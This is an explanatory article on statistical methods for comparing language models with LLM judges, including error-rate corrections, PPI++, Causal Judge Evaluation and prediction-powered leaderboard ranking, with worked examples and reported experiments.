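| Error rates used | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ratings) | 72% | 65% | 7 |
| A's rates for both | 70% | 58% | 12 |
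| B's rates for both | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| Each chatbot's own rates | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A shared correction divides the raw gap by Youden's J, which is 0.6 for the judge on A's replies. That would be right if the gap were real, because the judge would have shrunk it by the same factor. Here the gap is an error, and the division enlarges it. With 10,000 judged replies from each chatbot and 200 human ratings of A's replies, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 15 points, so the developer would confidently conclude that one chatbot is better.

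Switching formulas does not help. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula if it has to recover real gaps from one system's human ratings. Fiedler also derives the bias for the system that has no human ratings:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\theta\,(q_1'-q_1)-(1-\theta)(q_0'-q_0)}{J}$$

Here θ is that system's true share of acceptable outputs, and q₁′ and q₀′ are the judge's true sensitivity and specificity on it. The developer used q₁, q₀ and J from the other system instead. For chatbot B, the bias is 0.7 × (−0.1)/0.6, or −11.7 percentage points.

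### Why a judge's errors differ between systems

One reason is that some judges favour answers from their own model family. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. Three trained people also rated each answer. After accounting for the human scores, the researchers measured how much higher each judge rated its own answers and those from related models.

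GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The bias was small, at around 0.02, but it was comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which one came first. All three human raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, though any remaining variation in human ratings can exaggerate this kind of bias. The results were similar when the researchers used ratings from other model families instead of human ratings. All nine models are much weaker than models from late 2026.

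Using several judges may not solve the problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites an analysis in which, when all twelve judges chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Such errors matter less when one system is much better than the other. The same paper cites work by Brocai and Becker on ranking texts, in which disagreements were concentrated among pairs of similar quality and so had a limited effect on the overall order.

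### Fiedler's simulations and exam questions

Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracy differed by five points. When J was 0.3 on both, the expected gap in the raw ratings was only 1.5 points. Fiedler then made the judge better at rating one system than the other. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in J grew, and at a difference of 0.3 it was more biased and had lower coverage than the raw ratings. PPI++ with human ratings of both systems kept coverage near 95%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates avoided most of the bias but was less precise than PPI++.

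Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on real answers to MMLU-Pro questions, using the answer key in place of human ratings. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each system's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen's answers to those questions, as if Qwen were an existing product and Gemma 3 a new system that nobody had rated.

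The next table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets and Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ used as many labels as the shared correction, split between the two systems. The separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many.

| Subject | True gap | Raw ratings | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
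| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The raw ratings already ranked Gemma below Qwen, and the correction more than doubled their error. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. Using Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, did not help. It also accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, and its shared correction put Gemma 3 almost 22 points behind.

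In biology, PPI++ identified the better system but overestimated that system's lead by about ten points. Three of its four intervals, one for each combination of judge and labelling budget, missed the true gap. The calibration questions probably happened to favour Gemma more than the test questions did. PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration questions when J is low, which would explain why both judges led to almost the same overestimate.

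The raw gap in law was almost exactly right, but only because two large errors happened to cancel out. Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, while the true figures were 33% and 31%. The errors might not cancel out for another pair of systems.

### Checks before comparing two systems

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, the difference in J, and an interval for each figure. The developer should also state whether the systems share a calibration set. If J is low or differs clearly between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

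Using the same correction for both systems can be unsafe even when the interval for their difference in J includes zero. In maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02 even with about 430 labelled answers from each system, and the shared correction still produced a false winner.

The difference in J can also be zero when the judge is more lenient with one system. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is five points higher on B than on A and its specificity is five points lower. J is the same for both, but a shared correction with a J of 0.6 would raise B's estimate by 8.3 points under Fiedler's formula. Mistral Large showed a similar pattern in engineering. Its specificity was clearly lower on Gemma (0.64) than on Qwen (0.80), while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction overstated Gemma's lead by almost 20 points.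 Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer, especially when the judge may favour one system.

These checks need human ratings of both systems, which reduces the number of ratings that sharing saves. A developer who has those ratings can use them to correct each system's score separately. If two chatbots both score near 70%, the developer would need about 645 human ratings of each to measure the gap between them to within five points either way from human ratings alone. With PPI++ and unlimited simulated ratings that have a correlation of 0.63 with human ones, the developer would need about 390 of each.

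Using the same prompts for both systems also helps, because a hard prompt tends to lower both results, and its effect partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If human ratings of the two chatbots' replies have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the number of ratings needed falls from 645 to about 320 without any judge. The interval must account for this pairing, so Fiedler resamples whole questions, keeping both systems' answers together.

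### A product search example

Prediction-powered estimates have helped a company choose between real systems. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a test that compared three versions of a search system by the share of their top results that were relevant to the search. Experts produced 100 labels in two hours, and a model supplied 8,400 judgments. A later experiment with real customers confirmed the corrected estimates' ranking of the three versions, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%.

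The raw model judgments could not distinguish the three versions. Divekar attributes this to a similar upward bias for all three. But a constant bias would not change the gaps between them, so the judge probably also shrank the differences, as a judge with a low J does. The method chose correctly among three versions once, which is limited evidence of how often it picks the right one.

Divekar also measured the gain in precision on a public set of shopping searches. Adding ratings from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled searches lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give on their own. The gain was nearly the same with 3,000 model-rated searches as with 60,000. Claude 3 Haiku gave a standard error of 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), the full paper on the method, suggests that the estimate with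 Haiku was less precise because Haiku's scores separated relevant from irrelevant products less clearly.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

A developer comparing many systems may not want to collect a full calibration set for each. Causal Judge Evaluation, the method of Landesberg and Narayan, learns a correction on one system and checks it on every other system with a smaller set of costly labels, such as expert ratings or measures of user satisfaction.

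The method first uses isotonic regression to predict expert scores from the judge's scores. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never predicts a lower expert score for a higher judge score. Suppose replies with judge scores of 2, 3 and 4 have average expert scores of 40, 60 and 55, with equal numbers of replies at each judge score. Because the average falls from 60 to 55, the method pools the last two groups and predicts 57.5 for both, which leaves the overall average unchanged.

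A two-stage version also corrects for features such as length. It first predicts the expert score from the judge's score and the reply's length, then applies isotonic regression to that prediction. A long reply and a short one with the same judge score can therefore get different corrected scores.

For each new system, the developer collects costly labels for about 50 to 200 outputs and averages the actual score minus the corrected one. If this average differs clearly from zero, the correction doesn't carry over to that system. The test can detect when a judge overrates its own outputs. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the average difference was −0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the corrected scores were too high on average.

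Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five systems, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per rating, supplied the reference scores, so the results show how well a cheap model predicts a more expensive one's ratings, not how well it predicts human ratings.

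The method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, using reference scores for 5% of one system's responses, about 250 in all. It cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. Checking new systems would add 10% to 20% to the cost at first. The percentage added would be much larger if people supplied the labels, because checking four new systems would take 200 to 800 labels on top of the original 250.

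Correction improved the ranking only modestly. Averaged over all the sample sizes tested, the judge's raw scores put 91% of pairs in the right order and its corrected scores 94%. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included the deliberately unhelpful system. Correction helped much more with estimating the quality of the other four systems. Intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals from the corrected scores contained it about 95% of the time when they accounted for the uncertainty in the correction.

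The unhelpful system shows how a ranking can be correct even when a corrected score fails its check. Its corrected score was 0.31 too high on the 0–1 scale, but it still ranked last because its true quality was so low. In a comparison of two good systems, an error that large would determine which one ranked higher.

Like PPI, the correction can fail when only the systems' quality differs, because the same judge score then means something different for each system. In another experiment, one response won 51% of the target comparisons. Causal Judge Evaluation's estimate was 14 points too low when that response won 30% of the calibration comparisons, and 14 points too high when it won 70%. Rogan–Gladen stayed within one point on average, but its intervals were nine times as wide as Causal Judge Evaluation's when the calibration and target sets matched.

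### Platforms that choose which systems to compare

Another complication is that public leaderboards often use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. A platform might show the leading models more often to determine which is best, or show a new model often to place it quickly. Even so, the rankings can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the top model on the maths leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

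Leaderboards usually turn votes into Bradley–Terry scores, which predict how often model i beats model j:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A score gap of 1, for example, corresponds to winning 73% of the time. One score per model can't describe some patterns of wins, such as A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. The scores then depend on which pairs got the most votes, and collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't remove the distortion.

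Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, corrects for this with inverse-probability weights, which the platform knows exactly because it chose the pairs itself. A vote on a pair that had a 2% chance of appearing counts 50 times. For the win rate of a single pair, a, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\theta_a\approx\frac{\lambda_a}{N}\sum_{\text{unrated}}f_a(x_i)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{votes on }a}\frac{1}{\pi_t(a)}\bigl(y_t-\lambda_a f_a(x_t)\bigr)$$

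Here N is the number of prompts without human votes, and T is the total number of votes across all pairs. f is the judge's predicted chance that the first model wins, y is the actual vote (1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost), and π is the chance that the platform chose this pair. As in PPI++, λ controls how much the judge counts, but each pair can have its own λ. The platform can then rely on the judge for pairs where it predicts votes well and mostly ignore it for the others.

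### Why some random comparisons must remain

With λ = 1, the last bracket would be zero if the judge predicted every vote perfectly, and the platform could stop comparing the pair. Real votes are noisy, so no judge can predict them all. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, the estimate of its win rate generally can't gain precision at the usual rate as votes accumulate.

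For example, suppose the chance of choosing a pair is 1/√t at vote number t. The pair gets about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and 2,000 of the first million. The platform has collected 100 times as many votes, but this pair has only ten times as many. Its interval is therefore about three times narrower, rather than the ten times that 100 times as many votes would normally give. A platform can avoid this by choosing some pairs at random.

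### How much PP-Rank helps

The researchers tested PP-Rank on a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models. They used the average of ten models' ratings as the judge. Another model, trained to predict people's preferences, supplied the "human" votes. Each trial used 10,000 of these votes and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. The platform compared a random pair of models 10% of the time and two of the five leading models the rest of the time.

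Compared with weighted votes alone, PP-Rank lowered the mean squared error of the scores by 36%, about as much as collecting 55% more votes would. Its intervals were 19% narrower, and it ranked the models exactly right in 36% of trials instead of 29%. Its intervals for the gap between two models' scores had at least 88% coverage for every pair, close to the intended 90%. PPI++, which doesn't account for how the platform chose the pairs, had 0% coverage for at least one pair. When a different policy spread the comparisons almost evenly, PPI++'s lowest coverage was 86%.

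In a separate test, the researchers measured how often the platform could correctly certify the best model. Using only the votes, it did so in 38% of trials when it chose pairs at random and in 52% when it focused on models that might still be first. Adding the judge through PP-Rank raised this to 74%.

The gains may be smaller with real voters. The simulated voter always chose the response with the higher score unless the scores were close, when it declared a tie, but real people often disagree about the same two responses. The researchers also tuned the judge's predictions to match the simulated votes on a fifth of the prompts, and a real platform would have to collect human votes to do this.

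PP-Rank can also lower the cost of running the models. A fully synthetic test used four models with real prices of $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The platform compared the two cheapest models where it could, and made only as many random comparisons as it needed to match the precision of using votes alone. The saving depended on how closely the judge's predictions followed each model's true chance of winning.

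| Correlation with the true chance of winning | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The 53% saving is therefore a best case. It also comes entirely from running expensive models less often, because the number of human votes stayed at 5,000.

### Using a model only to choose the prompts

A platform can also use a language model to choose informative prompts and decide the winner from human votes alone. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test that works like a pair of bets, one on each model.

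Each bet starts with a stake of 1. With a cautious bet and randomly chosen prompts, a vote for a model might multiply the stake on that model by 1.2, and a vote against it by 0.8. If the model is no better than its rival, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The platform can stop as soon as either stake reaches 20. At this rate, that would take 17 votes if they all went to the same model, and more if the contest were close.

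The language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the platform picks those prompts more often. It adjusts the stakes to account for this selection, so bad predictions can slow the test but can't push the chance of naming the wrong winner above 5%. The researchers combined the test with a sorting method that decides which models to compare, and ranked models accurately with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. Part of that saving comes from stopping early and skipping unnecessary comparisons, neither of which requires a language model.
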